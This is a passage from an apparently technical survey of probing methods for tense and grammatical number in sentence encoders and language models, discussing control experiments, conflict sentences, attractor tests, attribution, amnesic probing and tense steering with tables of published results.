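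That last result is a problem for any measure based on learning speed, including the online code. It matters less for a dataset as large as Tense, where the first 1,600 labels can add only about 1,600 bits to the code as long as the probe does no worse than guessing. The hypothesis, however, applies to Tense with little change. A sentence vector may hold the words and their rough positions, and 100,000 labeled sentences may be enough for the probe to learn the rest.

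Kunz and Kuhlmann concede that restricted probes support conclusions about how easily a classifier can learn a task from the features in a representation, and many comparisons between layers need no more than that. They also make a stronger demand, for proof that a given probe is too weak to learn the task from the words alone. For linear probes, such proofs exist in simple cases. In the earlier example of sentences with one past and one present verb, x records which tense comes first and y records whether the main verb comes first. A linear probe that receives only x and y can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, however long it trains. If a linear probe on a network's vectors gets all four right, the vectors must contain some combination of x and y that the network computed.

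A random layer can also produce such combinations by chance, so the argument still needs a comparison with an untrained network. The argument works only on sentences where the verbs differ in tense. In the four sentences about Nora and the boy, a linear probe can get every label right from either verb, and limiting its size or training data would not show which verb it had used.

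## Tests in which the cue and the property come apart

In most sentences in the Tense task, the main verb has the same tense as the other verbs, so a probe can get the label from any of them. Researchers can learn more by changing the text an encoder trains on so that tense doesn't help with its task, or by testing the probe on sentences in which the main verb and the other verbs differ in tense.

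### Encoders that don't need the property

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether finding a property such as tense in an encoder's vectors shows that the encoder learned it because its task required it. The tests used Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum. The encoders were trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The training data came from MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 such pairs.

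For each property they kept only the pairs in which both sentences have the same value. This left 69,652 pairs with past-tense main verbs, 102,452 with singular subjects and 43,178 with singular objects. A property L that never varies has zero entropy, so its mutual information with the correct answer T is also zero:

H(L) = 0, therefore I(T; L) = 0

Encoding L does not help an encoder trained on these pairs. For comparison, Ravichander and colleagues trained the same encoders on random MultiNLI samples of the same size, in which the property varies. They ran the three probing tasks on both sets of encoders, using a probe with one hidden layer of 200 units. Each cell gives probe accuracy in percent, first for the random sample and then for the controlled data.

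| Encoder | Tense | SubjNum | ObjNum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| BiLSTM, average of states | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| BiLSTM-max | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| BiLSTM-last | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

Removing any need for the property costs at most 2.6 points, and in two of the twelve comparisons the controlled encoder does slightly better.

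The control is imperfect. Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences automatically, and their labels matched the original SentEval labels only 88 to 89 percent of the time, so perhaps a tenth of the "constant" sentences have the other value. The filter for tense also applies only to the main verb. Verbs in subordinate clauses can still be past or present, and telling them apart might help with inference. The tense of the main clause was therefore of little use to the encoders, but tense in general may have helped somewhat.

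Most of the information seems to come from the pretrained word vectors. The encoders started from GloVe vectors, which are similar to fastText. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead and trained on all of MultiNLI, Tense accuracy fell from 75–84 percent to 60–63 percent. SubjNum accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points and ObjNum accuracy by 6 to 11.

Further training on inference may remove some of this information. With GloVe vectors, the probe's score on SubjNum falls from 81.5 percent when BiLSTM-last is trained on 102,452 pairs to 71.8 percent when it is trained on the full set. Its score on Tense falls from 80.4 to 74.6 percent.

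Ravichander and colleagues also repeated the controlled experiment with random starting vectors. The two kinds of training data again gave scores within two points of each other, all above chance. The researchers conclude that encoders learn properties that their training task doesn't require. But the Tense scores, 61 to 64 percent, are about the same as probes get from a BERT with entirely random weights. The vectors may only preserve some information about which words the sentence contained, and inference training may have added nothing about tense.

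### An irrelevant letter

A synthetic experiment in the same study avoids some of these complications. The premise and hypothesis are strings of the letters a and b, and the answer is "entailed" if both begin with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues then inserted the letter c somewhere after the first position, following one of four rules, and trained a BiLSTM on 20,000 pairs for each rule. The probe predicts whether a string contains c.

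| Dataset | Strings that receive a c | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half of all strings | 90.3 |
| Uncorrelated | Premises that begin with a | 93.6 |
| Partial | Premises and hypotheses that begin with a | 91.1 |
| Full | Both strings, whenever the answer is "entailed" | 100.0 |

The network solved its task perfectly in all four cases. In the noise condition, c was unrelated to the answer or anything else in the string, yet the probe still detected it nine times out of ten. The probe's training data contained c at random, so the probe couldn't use the first letter as a stand-in. Smaller encoders solved the task equally well but gave lower probe scores, which suggests that encoders retain irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

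A probe can therefore decode a property that the network did not need for its training task. The experiments do not show that high scores on Tense come from the majority cue, because they used the usual probing sentences, in which the cue and the property mostly agree. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that a successful probe indicates only that "some property correlated with a linguistic property of interest is encoded". Identifying that property requires probing sentences in which the cue and the property disagree.

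### How to build a conflict test

A conflict test needs each sentence in four versions. The target word takes both of its values, and so do the other verbs or nouns. These invented examples do this for the three tasks:

| Task and label | Majority cue agrees | Majority cue conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Tense, past | The baker who lived upstairs and worked nights sold old clocks. | The baker who lives upstairs and works nights sold old clocks. |
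| Tense, present | The baker who lives upstairs and works nights sells old clocks. | The baker who lived upstairs and worked nights sells old clocks. |
| SubjNum, singular | The letter from the lawyer about the house arrived. | The letter from the lawyers about the houses arrived. |
| SubjNum, plural | The letters from the lawyers about the houses arrived. | The letters from the lawyer about the house arrived. |
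| ObjNum, singular | The farmer sold the horse beside the barn. | The farmers sold the horse beside the barns. |
| ObjNum, plural | The farmers sold the horses beside the barns. | The farmer sold the horses beside the barn. |

All versions of a sentence have the same length and structure, so a drop in accuracy between the columns can't be due to long or unusual sentences. The number sentences use only "the" and past-tense verbs, so determiners and verb agreement give no clue to number.

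Word position could still give the answer away. The main verb comes last in these Tense sentences, the subject is always the first noun, and the object is always the first noun after the verb. The test should therefore include sentences that break those patterns:

- Tense: "The baker sold the clocks that look new and keep good time."
- SubjNum: "Behind the houses near the rivers the dog barked."
- ObjNum: "The farmers showed the boys the horse."

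A stricter version uses pairs of sentences that contain exactly the same words:

- Tense: "The man who lives here left" (past) and "The man who left lives here" (present).
- SubjNum: "The key beside the boxes rusted" (singular) and "The boxes beside the key rusted" (plural).
- ObjNum: "The farmers saw the horse" (singular) and "The horse saw the farmers" (plural).

The two sentences in a pair have the same average of context-free word vectors. A probe trained on such averages must give both sentences the same answer, so it scores exactly 50 percent. A higher score requires information about word order or structure.

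It would take less work to use the existing test sets, which already contain about 480 conflict sentences for Tense, 2,410 for SubjNum and 2,130 for ObjNum. Anyone with a trained probe can score these sentences separately once they have checked the labels. At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error would be 1.8 points for Tense and less than 1 point for the other two.

### What each outcome would mean

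The interpretation of these tests depends on how the probe was trained. If it was trained on the original sentences, the tests show what a probe learns from those sentences. If the training sentences were balanced so that the cue agrees with the label exactly half the time, the cue doesn't help predict the label, and the probe has to use other information in the vectors.

| Original training, conflict sentences | Balanced training, conflict sentences | Interpretation |
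|---|---|---|
| High | High | The vectors mark the property, and the probe was already using something better than the majority cue. |
| Low | High | The vectors mark the property, but the original data let the probe get by with the cue. |
| Low | Low | There is no evidence that these vectors mark the property in a form this probe can use. |

Accuracy on conflict sentences can be well below 50 percent. A probe that ignored both the cue and the property would get about half of them right, but one that always followed the cue would get them all wrong. If a probe follows the cue on a share f of the conflict sentences and gets the rest right, its accuracy on them is 1 − f.

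The second row matters most when deciding whether to discard a task, because that result would mean the problem is in the dataset, not the model, and the task needs better sentences. The first row isn't conclusive either, because a probe can do well on SubjNum conflict sentences by using position. The untrained BiLSTM-max must already get at least 41 percent of these sentences right, so a trained network needs to be compared with an untrained one.

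A conflict test could also reveal differences between layers that the ceiling effect hides. Two layers that both score 98 percent overall might score 60 and 90 percent on conflict sentences, which would make accuracy worth plotting by layer.

### Agreement tests with distracting nouns

Linguists have long used sentences of this kind to study agreement. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) applied the idea to neural networks. They trained an LSTM, a network that processes one word at a time, to predict from the beginning of a Wikipedia sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", whether the next verb would be singular or plural. A baseline network received only the nouns, in their original order.

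The LSTM was wrong in 0.83 percent of about 1.2 million test cases, and the baseline that saw only common nouns was wrong in 4.2 percent. A list of nouns is therefore enough to get about 95 percent of ordinary sentences right, close to the share that the majority cue covers in Tense. The two networks differ by only 3.4 points in overall accuracy.

The LSTM and the noun-only baseline perform very differently on the hard cases. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, meaning that it differed in number from the subject, the LSTM's error rate rose to 6.5 percent for singular subjects and 5.4 percent for plural ones. The noun-only baseline was wrong 46.4 percent of the time. With four attractors, the error rates were 17.6 percent for the LSTM and up to 84 percent for the baselines. Two networks with accuracies of 99 and 96 percent had learned quite different things, but this was visible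 only on a small minority of sentences, where their error rates were about 40 points apart. Two layers or two models that are tied on Tense could also have learned different things.

In the attractor tests, the LSTM made errors on 3.2 percent of sentences with one attractor and no relative clause. The error rate rose to 9.9 percent with a relative clause, and to 25 percent when the word "that" was left out (as in "The landmarks this article lists here are"). The network had learned some structure but relied heavily on small grammatical words to find it. A conflict test for SubjNum should therefore include sentences with and without such words.

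Linzen and colleagues trained their network directly on verb number. A language model trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder cases, and they concluded that such training was insufficient. Later work overturned that conclusion. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, found that LSTMs do learn these dependencies if they have enough capacity. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review, reports that Gulordava and colleagues had similar success in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian with networks trained only on next-word prediction. A poor result on conflict sentences may therefore reflect one model's size or training, so researchers should repeat the test on each model they want to make claims about.

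These experiments measure a network's predictions about a verb it hasn't seen yet, whereas SubjNum tests whether a probe can recover the subject's number from a vector for the finished sentence. A model could predict the right verb but no longer encode the subject's number in an easily recoverable form by the end of the sentence. The masked-verb experiment by Jawahar and colleagues is closer, since it uses a probe and counts attractors, but its label is the verb's number and its sentences don't come from SubjNum.

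### Distance, depth and nouns of the same number

Attractors also cause problems for probes designed to recover sentence structure directly. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) studied structural probes, which transform word vectors so that the distance between two of them matches the number of steps between the words in a parse tree. Joining the closest words then yields a predicted tree. They trained these probes on 11,827 sentences of English web text, using layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They then tested them on natural sentences and on 80,000 sentences built from templates.

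The probe's accuracy fell as the two related words moved apart and as the structure became more deeply nested. Inserting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points at a distance of three words. For the most deeply nested words, the probe did no better than the raw distances between the model's vectors. The predictability of the words made little difference. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to connect the verb to both nouns.

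Conflict sentences usually need extra words between subject and verb, so accuracy on them could fall because of the distance. The four-way design keeps this distance constant. Varying it separately, by adding adverbs that contain no nouns or tensed verbs, would show how much of the difficulty comes from distance.

Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that one of the two structural probes they studied did worse when the subject and the nearest noun had the same number, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. They suggest that this probe links the verb to any nearby noun whose form is compatible. The verb's ending rules out "cats" in "The mouse by the cats moves", but it doesn't rule out "cat" in "The mouse by the cat moves". Present-tense conflict sentences could therefore be too easy for a SubjNum probe, because the verb's form shows the subject's number. This is a reason to use past-tense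 verbs such as "arrived".

The errors could come from the models or from the probes. Most of the related words in the training text were next to each other, so the probes may have learned to favor neighbors even where the model's vectors contain better information. Retraining the probes on balanced sentences would help decide this, as it would for Tense.

### Minimal pairs in recent models

A minimal pair is a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in as little as one word. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell the two sentences apart using the last token's vector at every layer of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion weights. One of their pairs is "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". At the last layer, the probes scored 97 percent on syntax. When asked in a prompt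 which sentence was better, the models scored 56.1 percent.

The pairs make some simple cues useless. If "are" and "was" each appear equally often in good and bad sentences, neither word predicts the label, so the probe needs information about how the verb relates to its subject. In the mice example, though, the subject is next to the verb, so checking adjacent words would be enough. Only pairs with a distracting noun require the model to find the subject.

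He and colleagues also corrected for what the probe could do by itself. They gave each sentence a fixed random vector, trained a probe on those vectors, and multiplied the real score by 1 + (0.5 − r)/0.5, where r is the score with random vectors. A random vector encodes nothing about the sentence's words, so r can't show whether those words offer a shortcut.

A control in Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, is more useful here. They tested 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion weights, using a very simple probe. It takes the average vector μ₁ of the grammatical sentences and the average μ₀ of the ungrammatical ones, and classifies a new, centered vector x by the sign of

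(μ₁ − μ₀) · x

For part of the data, they also applied the probe to the token just before one sentence becomes ungrammatical. At that token the two sentences may already differ in wording, but not yet in grammaticality. Accuracy there was between 2.6 points below and 1.7 points above that of probes fitted on shuffled labels. At later positions, the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a wide range of models, and they also worked on grammatical phenomena they had not been fitted on. A cue specific to one construction would not transfer in this way.

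The results make it more plausible that current models relate verbs to their subjects. They don't validate SubjNum, because a vector could encode that something in the sentence is wrong without making the subject's number easy to read. But a researcher could adapt the method by fitting a direction for subject number on one construction and testing it on conflict sentences built from another.

### Testing probes on new topics

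In *Topic Aware Probing*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024) tested all three tasks on unfamiliar data. They sorted the sentences into topics by which words tend to occur together, trained a probe on one topic, and tested it on new sentences from that topic and from the others. They repeated this with between 5 and 50 topics. They made the sentence vectors by averaging either GloVe vectors or the token vectors at each layer of BERT and RoBERTa.

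The scores below are areas under the ROC curve. For Tense, this is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen past sentence a higher "past" score than a randomly chosen present one, so 0.5 is chance. The BERT columns show the scores for its best layer.

| Task | GloVe, same topic | GloVe, new topics | BERT, same topic | BERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 0.928 | 0.867 | 0.950 | 0.915 |
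| SubjNum | 0.876 | 0.823 | 0.922 | 0.887 |
| ObjNum | 0.860 | 0.787 | 0.906 | 0.859 |

When GloVe probes were tested on new topics, their scores fell more on these three tasks than on any of the other six SentEval tasks in the study. BERT's scores fell less, so its lead over GloVe grew from 0.022 to 0.048 on Tense, from 0.047 to 0.064 on SubjNum and from 0.047 to 0.071 on ObjNum. Evidently, probes on both kinds of vector used some topic-specific vocabulary, and BERT's vectors contained more information that was also useful on other topics.

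Changing the topic doesn't remove the majority cue. Neighboring verbs tend to share a tense whatever the topic, which may be why GloVe still reaches 0.867 on Tense with new topics. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher also split each topic at random while balancing the labels, so the same main verb or subject could be a target in both the training and the test sentences. Conneau and colleagues had designed their split to prevent this. Some of the advantage on familiar topics may therefore come from memorized target words.

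Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher conclude more broadly that BERT and RoBERTa rely primarily on topic. They treat GloVe as a measure of topic information because it does no better than chance at detecting swapped words. But any average of word vectors would fail that test, even if the vectors clearly encoded tense and number. Their other evidence is that the models do better on tasks that are more sensitive to topic, with correlations of 0.28 for BERT and 0.33 for RoBERTa. With so few tasks, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance.

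Withholding a whole source of text from training is a harsher test. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) does this for probes that predict how well a language learner writes. Exam questions tie certain topics to certain levels, so a probe can use topic as a proxy for level, but this fails on a corpus with different questions. For Tense, a researcher could train a probe on novels and test it on news reports, where a past-tense "said" often introduces a statement in the present tense.

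### A probe trained without its concept

Another way to look for correlated features is to train a second probe on the first one's mistakes. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, did this with ResNet50, an image recognition network, and 148 concepts such as "horse" and "car". They trained an ordinary probe for each concept and collected its false positives, the images it wrongly classified as containing the concept. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the concept.

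The second probe was trained without any correct examples of the concept, but it identified the concept in new images with 74 percent accuracy on average, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probe. The two probes also learned similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions). For comparison, probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Visualizations suggested that the "car" probe responded partly to roads and vegetation. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is an unreliable sign that a probe represents its intended concept.

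The similarity arises partly because the first probe selected the images used to train the second. Some false positives may also resemble the concept itself, as a cow resembles a horse, so a probe trained on them isn't necessarily using the background. Each probe had only 100 training images, so it could pick up accidental features far more easily than a probe trained on the 100,000 sentences in Tense. The result shows that an accurate probe can be largely aligned with correlated features, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

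The procedure would transfer easily to Tense. A researcher would collect present-tense sentences that the probe labels "past", and train a second probe to separate them from other present-tense sentences. If the second probe did well on the real task, the researcher could see why from the collected sentences, many of which would probably contain past-tense verbs in subordinate clauses. The researcher would need to check the labels first. If the parser had wrongly marked a past-tense sentence as present, the probe's correct answer would count as a false positive, and the second probe would then learn from a real example of the past tense.

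### Which tests cover the three datasets

Ravichander and colleagues and Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher used Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum, but neither study tested sentences in which the majority cue conflicts with the label. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) used test sets of longer sentences and of sentences chosen to be unlike the training data, but the only SentEval tasks it covered were word content and bigram shift. The experiments with attractors, structural probes and minimal pairs used other sentences and labels, and *Probing the Probes* used images.

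The most direct test, and the easiest to run, is to score separately the sentences already in the test sets where the cue and the property conflict. Conneau and colleagues, however, reported only a single accuracy for each task.

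## Which words the probe reads and what the model uses

A probe's score doesn't show which words its answers depend on, or whether the language model uses the same information. Researchers study the first question with attribution methods, which divide a probe's output among the tokens of a sentence. They study the second by altering the model's vectors and checking whether its predictions change.

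### How much each token contributes

Mohebbi and colleagues applied attribution to Tense and ObjNum in BERT. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run a sentence through BERT and average its token vectors at one layer, leaving out the special first token. Call the average h_avg.
2. Train a probe on these averages, with a separate probe for each layer.
3. For each test sentence, take the probability y that the probe gives to the correct label, and compute its gradient. The gradient shows how much y would change if each number in h_avg changed slightly.
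4. Multiply each token's vector hᵢ by the gradient, number by number, and add up the products.

The result is the token's score:

score(i) = (∂y/∂h_avg) · hᵢ

The formula is easiest to understand for a linear probe with weights w. The total that such a probe compares with its threshold is a sum with one term per token:

w·h_avg = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) / n

A token's score is proportional to its term in this sum. A positive score means the token pushes the probe toward the correct label.

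Accuracy on Tense was 87 percent at layer 1 and 89 percent from layer 4 to layer 12, while accuracy on ObjNum stayed between 82 and 86 percent. Mohebbi and colleagues also compared their averages with the first-token vectors that Jawahar and colleagues had used. At layer 1, averaging added five points on Tense and seven on ObjNum, but from layer 5 it barely changed Tense accuracy. Much of the early rise in BERT's Tense curve therefore depends on the choice of vector.

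They then listed the highest-scoring tokens among those that occur more than 128 times. For Tense, the pieces "##ed" and "##s" had a strong influence at every layer. For ObjNum, "##s" ranked near the top, along with the articles. "##" marks a piece that continues a word. BERT's tokenizer usually keeps common words such as "fell" whole and splits rarer ones, so these pieces come from less common verbs and nouns.

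The frequency threshold favors endings because many verbs share a piece such as "##ed", while most individual verbs are too rare to pass. The list therefore shows that the probe relies on endings, but not that it relies on them more than on whole forms such as "fell".

The "##s" piece can mark either a plural noun or a present-tense verb. Mohebbi and colleagues plotted its vectors from different sentences with t-SNE, a method that draws similar vectors close together in two dimensions. After the first few layers, the vectors formed two clusters, one for each use. "Men" and "children", which are plural without an "s", fell near the noun cluster, and "does" and "works" fell near the verb cluster. BERT thus uses context to distinguish the ending's two meanings. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't merely match spelling, and it doesn't depend on a trained classifier.

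To check the attribution scores, they retrained the probes on a tenth of the data, or 10,000 sentences. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.84 for Tense and 0.60 for ObjNum, averaged over layers. They concluded that the classifier did not play a major role. But 10,000 sentences are plenty for learning the majority cue, so a probe that relied on that cue could produce equally stable scores.

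### Is reading a suffix a shortcut?

Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", so recognizing that ending is a large part of knowing how English marks tense. A probe that uses it to tell "winced" from "winces" is therefore using grammatical information, not a shortcut. But the ending alone is not always enough to identify a sentence's tense. In "The wounded soldier sleeps", "wounded" is an adjective and the sentence is in the present tense.

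For the Tense task, Eisenstein's causal definition makes the ending "##ed" genuine evidence only when it is on the main verb; on any other verb, it is a spurious cue.

Attribution could help distinguish a probe that counts verb tenses from one that finds the main verb. Suppose a linear probe adds 1 for each past-tense verb and subtracts 1 for each present-tense verb. For "The guard who watches the gate and keeps the keys fell asleep", the total is −1, and the probe wrongly predicts "present". If the vectors also mark which verb heads the main clause, "fell" might contribute 3 and the other two verbs −0.5 each, for a total of 2 and a correct prediction. On conflict sentences, a probe that finds the main verb should give it more weight than the other verbs.

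Mohebbi and colleagues ran a similar test on BShift, the task of detecting swapped words. They marked the swapped tokens with 1 and all others with 0, then correlated these marks with the attribution scores. In the altered sentences, the correlation grew over the first few layers. They did not do the same for the main verbs in Tense or the objects in ObjNum.

Even that test would have a weakness, because attention mixes information between tokens. By layer 8, the vector at "keeps" may contain information about "fell", so a high score for that position doesn't prove that the word "keeps" mattered. A researcher can check by editing the sentence. If changing "fell" to "falls" reverses the probe's answer and changing "keeps" to "kept" does not, the probe depends on the main verb.

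### Removing a property from the vectors

Attribution explains the probe's answers, but the model may not use the information the probe finds. Ravichander and colleagues showed that a network can keep information its task doesn't require. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing that property and measuring how much the model's performance drops.

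Suppose a linear probe with weights θ can predict the property from a vector h. The probe depends on h only through the product θ·h, so the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along θ:

h′ = h − θ(θ·h) / ‖θ‖²

θ·h′ is zero for every word, so this probe can no longer tell words apart. For example, if h is (3, 4) and θ is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researcher trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. The researcher then passes the altered vectors through the rest of the model.

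Removing any directions could harm a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows their results for BERT's final layer, in percent. The task is to reproduce a word in the input, which unaltered BERT does correctly 94 percent of the time.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
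|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can find the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, yet removing that information does not hurt the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information hurts it a great deal. The result for a sixth property, the grammatical relation between words, is hard to interpret because removing it took away 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

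Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only about 0.09 with importance. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because there are few properties and their guessing baselines differ widely. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a probe can succeed on a property the model doesn't use at that layer, though the model may have used it at an earlier one.

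Elazar and colleagues warn that the procedure removes only what linear probes can find, and that those probes may rely on features that happen to correlate with the label. This is a serious limitation for Tense, because a probe trained on the usual sentences may have learned the majority cue, and removing everything it finds would remove that cue as well. If the model's predictions got worse, we wouldn't know whether losing the cue or losing the property was responsible. The test needs a prediction that depends on the property itself.

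### The number encoding that BERT relies on

Lasri and colleagues chose subject–verb agreement for this reason. They hid the verb in sentences from the Wikipedia dataset of Linzen and colleagues, and checked whether BERT gave a higher probability to the form that agrees with the subject. BERT needs the subject's number to do this. They then erased number from the vector of the subject noun or of the hidden verb, one layer at a time.

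The table shows how many percentage points agreement accuracy fell.

| Layer | Number erased at the noun | Number erased at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions at these layers cost at most one point.

Lasri and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a probe for grammatical number can find information the model uses. They removed directions found by ordinary linear probes, and BERT lost much of its ability to choose the right verb form. The order across layers also makes sense, since BERT first depends on the number encoded at the noun, where the information starts. By layer 9, it has moved the information elsewhere, and its choice depends on the encoding at the masked verb.

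The result also shows that a probe's accuracy can stay flat while the model's use of the information changes. A probe can read a noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, but after layer 8 BERT's choice of verb no longer depends on the number encoded there. This change is visible only in the effects of the intervention.

BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb encoding from a noun did no harm, and neither did erasing the noun encoding from a hidden verb. In the first six layers, the noun and verb directions were roughly opposite. One likely reason is that a final "s" marks the plural in "keys" but the singular in "hangs". A SubjNum probe that receives an average of all the token vectors has to recover the subject's number from a mix of both encodings.

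Lasri and colleagues also traced how the subject's number reaches the verb. Cutting the attention from the hidden verb to the subject over a range of layers lowered performance by about 10 points at most. When they stopped every token from attending to the subject, the loss reached about 40 points. Most of the information therefore travels through other words in the sentence, so a sentence vector, such as the last token's, could plausibly contain the subject's number too.

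It is unclear how well BERT identifies the subject when a sentence contains attractors, which are other nouns that differ from the subject in number. Lasri and colleagues did not report separate results for such sentences, and they state that they are not making claims about the model's syntactic abilities. In most of the dataset's sentences, a model could guess the right verb form from nearby nouns. Their experiment shows that BERT uses the number it encodes at the subject, but a SubjNum probe could still predict number from other nouns.

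### Steering the tense of new sentences

For tense, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, added information instead of removing it. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two models far larger than BERT. Probes on whole-sentence vectors scored above 90 percent from the embedding layer onward, and the best tense probe was essentially perfect. (The measure is F1, which combines how many cases of a class a probe finds with how often it is right when it names that class.)

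They calculated a direction for each tense and added it to the last token's vector each time the model generated a new token:

h′ = h + α × (direction for the target tense)

The factor α sets the strength of the steering. In one example, Llama wrote "The sun is shining brightly in the sky" without steering and "The sun was shining brightly on the day of the wedding" with the past direction added.

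When the models wrote a sentence of their own, steering produced an acceptable sentence in the target tense 94 percent of the time in Llama and 96 percent in Qwen. When they had to repeat a given sentence or change its tense, the best result was 73 percent. Each figure is for the best combination of layer and steering strength. Klerings and colleagues also used their own tense probes to judge the output, although they first ran the finished sentence through the model again without steering.

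In a handful of examples that they examined closely, the result depended on which token they intervened at. Llama, for example, changed "It is snowing" to "It was snowing" when they intervened at the token just before the verb, but not when they intervened at the verb itself. We would expect this if the model uses the direction to choose the verb's form. But steering often changed the topic along with the tense, as in the sentence about the wedding, so the direction may contain more than tense.

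The experiment shows that a tense direction can control what a current model writes, but not that the model distinguishes the main verb's tense from that of other verbs. Klerings and colleagues used only sentences with a single combination of tense and aspect, so there were no conflict sentences, and even a count of verb forms would do well on their data.

### Structure and surface rules in French

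Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022), in *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations*, did separate the easy sentences from the hard ones. They compared two kinds of agreement in French that look similar but work differently:

- **Subject and verb:** in "les livres que Paul aime restent ici" (the books that Paul likes stay here), "restent" is plural because "livres" is its subject.
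- **Object and participle:** in "les livres que Paul a lus" (the books that Paul has read), "lus" is plural because its object comes before it. According to grammarians, the number reaches the participle through the relative pronoun "que".

The study tested a transformer trained on French Wikipedia, along with an LSTM. The test was whether each model, given the words before the verb or participle, preferred the correct form. The study also tested five surface rules that need no grammar. The table shows accuracy in percent.

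| | Subject and verb | Object and participle |
|---|---|---|
| First noun | 83.7 | 69.5 |
| Nearest noun | 77.5 | 88.6 |
| Nearest word marked for number | 66.9 | 60.3 |
| Majority number | 75.9 | 70.0 |
| Noun before the nearest "que" | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| Transformer, all sentences | 98.9 | 94.6 |
| Transformer, sentences where every rule fails | 94.1 | 73.8 |

On the object–participle sentences, the simple rule about "que" is more accurate than the transformer, so a score of about 95 percent on the full set is no evidence of grammatical knowledge. The last row is much more informative, because a model that followed any one of the five rules would get none of these sentences right. The transformer got 94.1 percent right for verbs and 73.8 percent for participles, while the LSTM did worse than chance.

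The hard sets are small, with 269 and 987 sentences, and almost all of their correct forms are plural, so a model that always chose the plural would do very well on them. But a general preference for plurals can't explain the transformer's success, because across the full datasets it was more accurate on singular forms than on plural ones. When Li and colleagues made the sentences meaningless but still grammatical by replacing the content words with random words of the same type, the transformer's accuracy on subject–verb agreement fell only from 98.9 to 95.5 percent, and its accuracy on participles fell even less.

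Next, they stopped the model from attending to selected words when it chose the form. Hiding "que" lowered overall accuracy from 94.6 to 78.8 percent for participles, but only from 98.9 to 96.7 percent for verbs. This matches the grammatical analysis, in which "que" matters for the participle and not for the main verb. The surface rule about "que" explains the result less well, because hiding the word also lowered accuracy on participles from 73.8 to 30.8 percent in the sentences where that rule gives the wrong answer.

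Ordinary probes did not detect this difference. They were trained on individual words to predict the number of the verb or participle, and their results were nearly the same for both kinds of agreement. Average accuracy was 92 to 93 percent on the words between the noun and the form that agrees with it, but only 74 to 78 percent on the words after that form. This decline matters for SubjNum because it suggests that a model can use the subject's number correctly even if that information weakens before the last token.

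These results make it much more plausible that a transformer represents structure, even though surface rules solve most of the sentences. But like the agreement tests of Linzen and colleagues, they concern a model's predictions and don't validate probe scores on SubjNum or ObjNum.

### Tense, number and brain recordings

Oota, Gupta and Toneva, in *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2023), come closer to the original datasets. They trained probes on the SentEval versions of Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum, tested them on a spoken story, and then removed each property from BERT's vectors. They mainly wanted to know whether this would make the vectors worse at predicting the brain activity of 18 people who had listened to the story.

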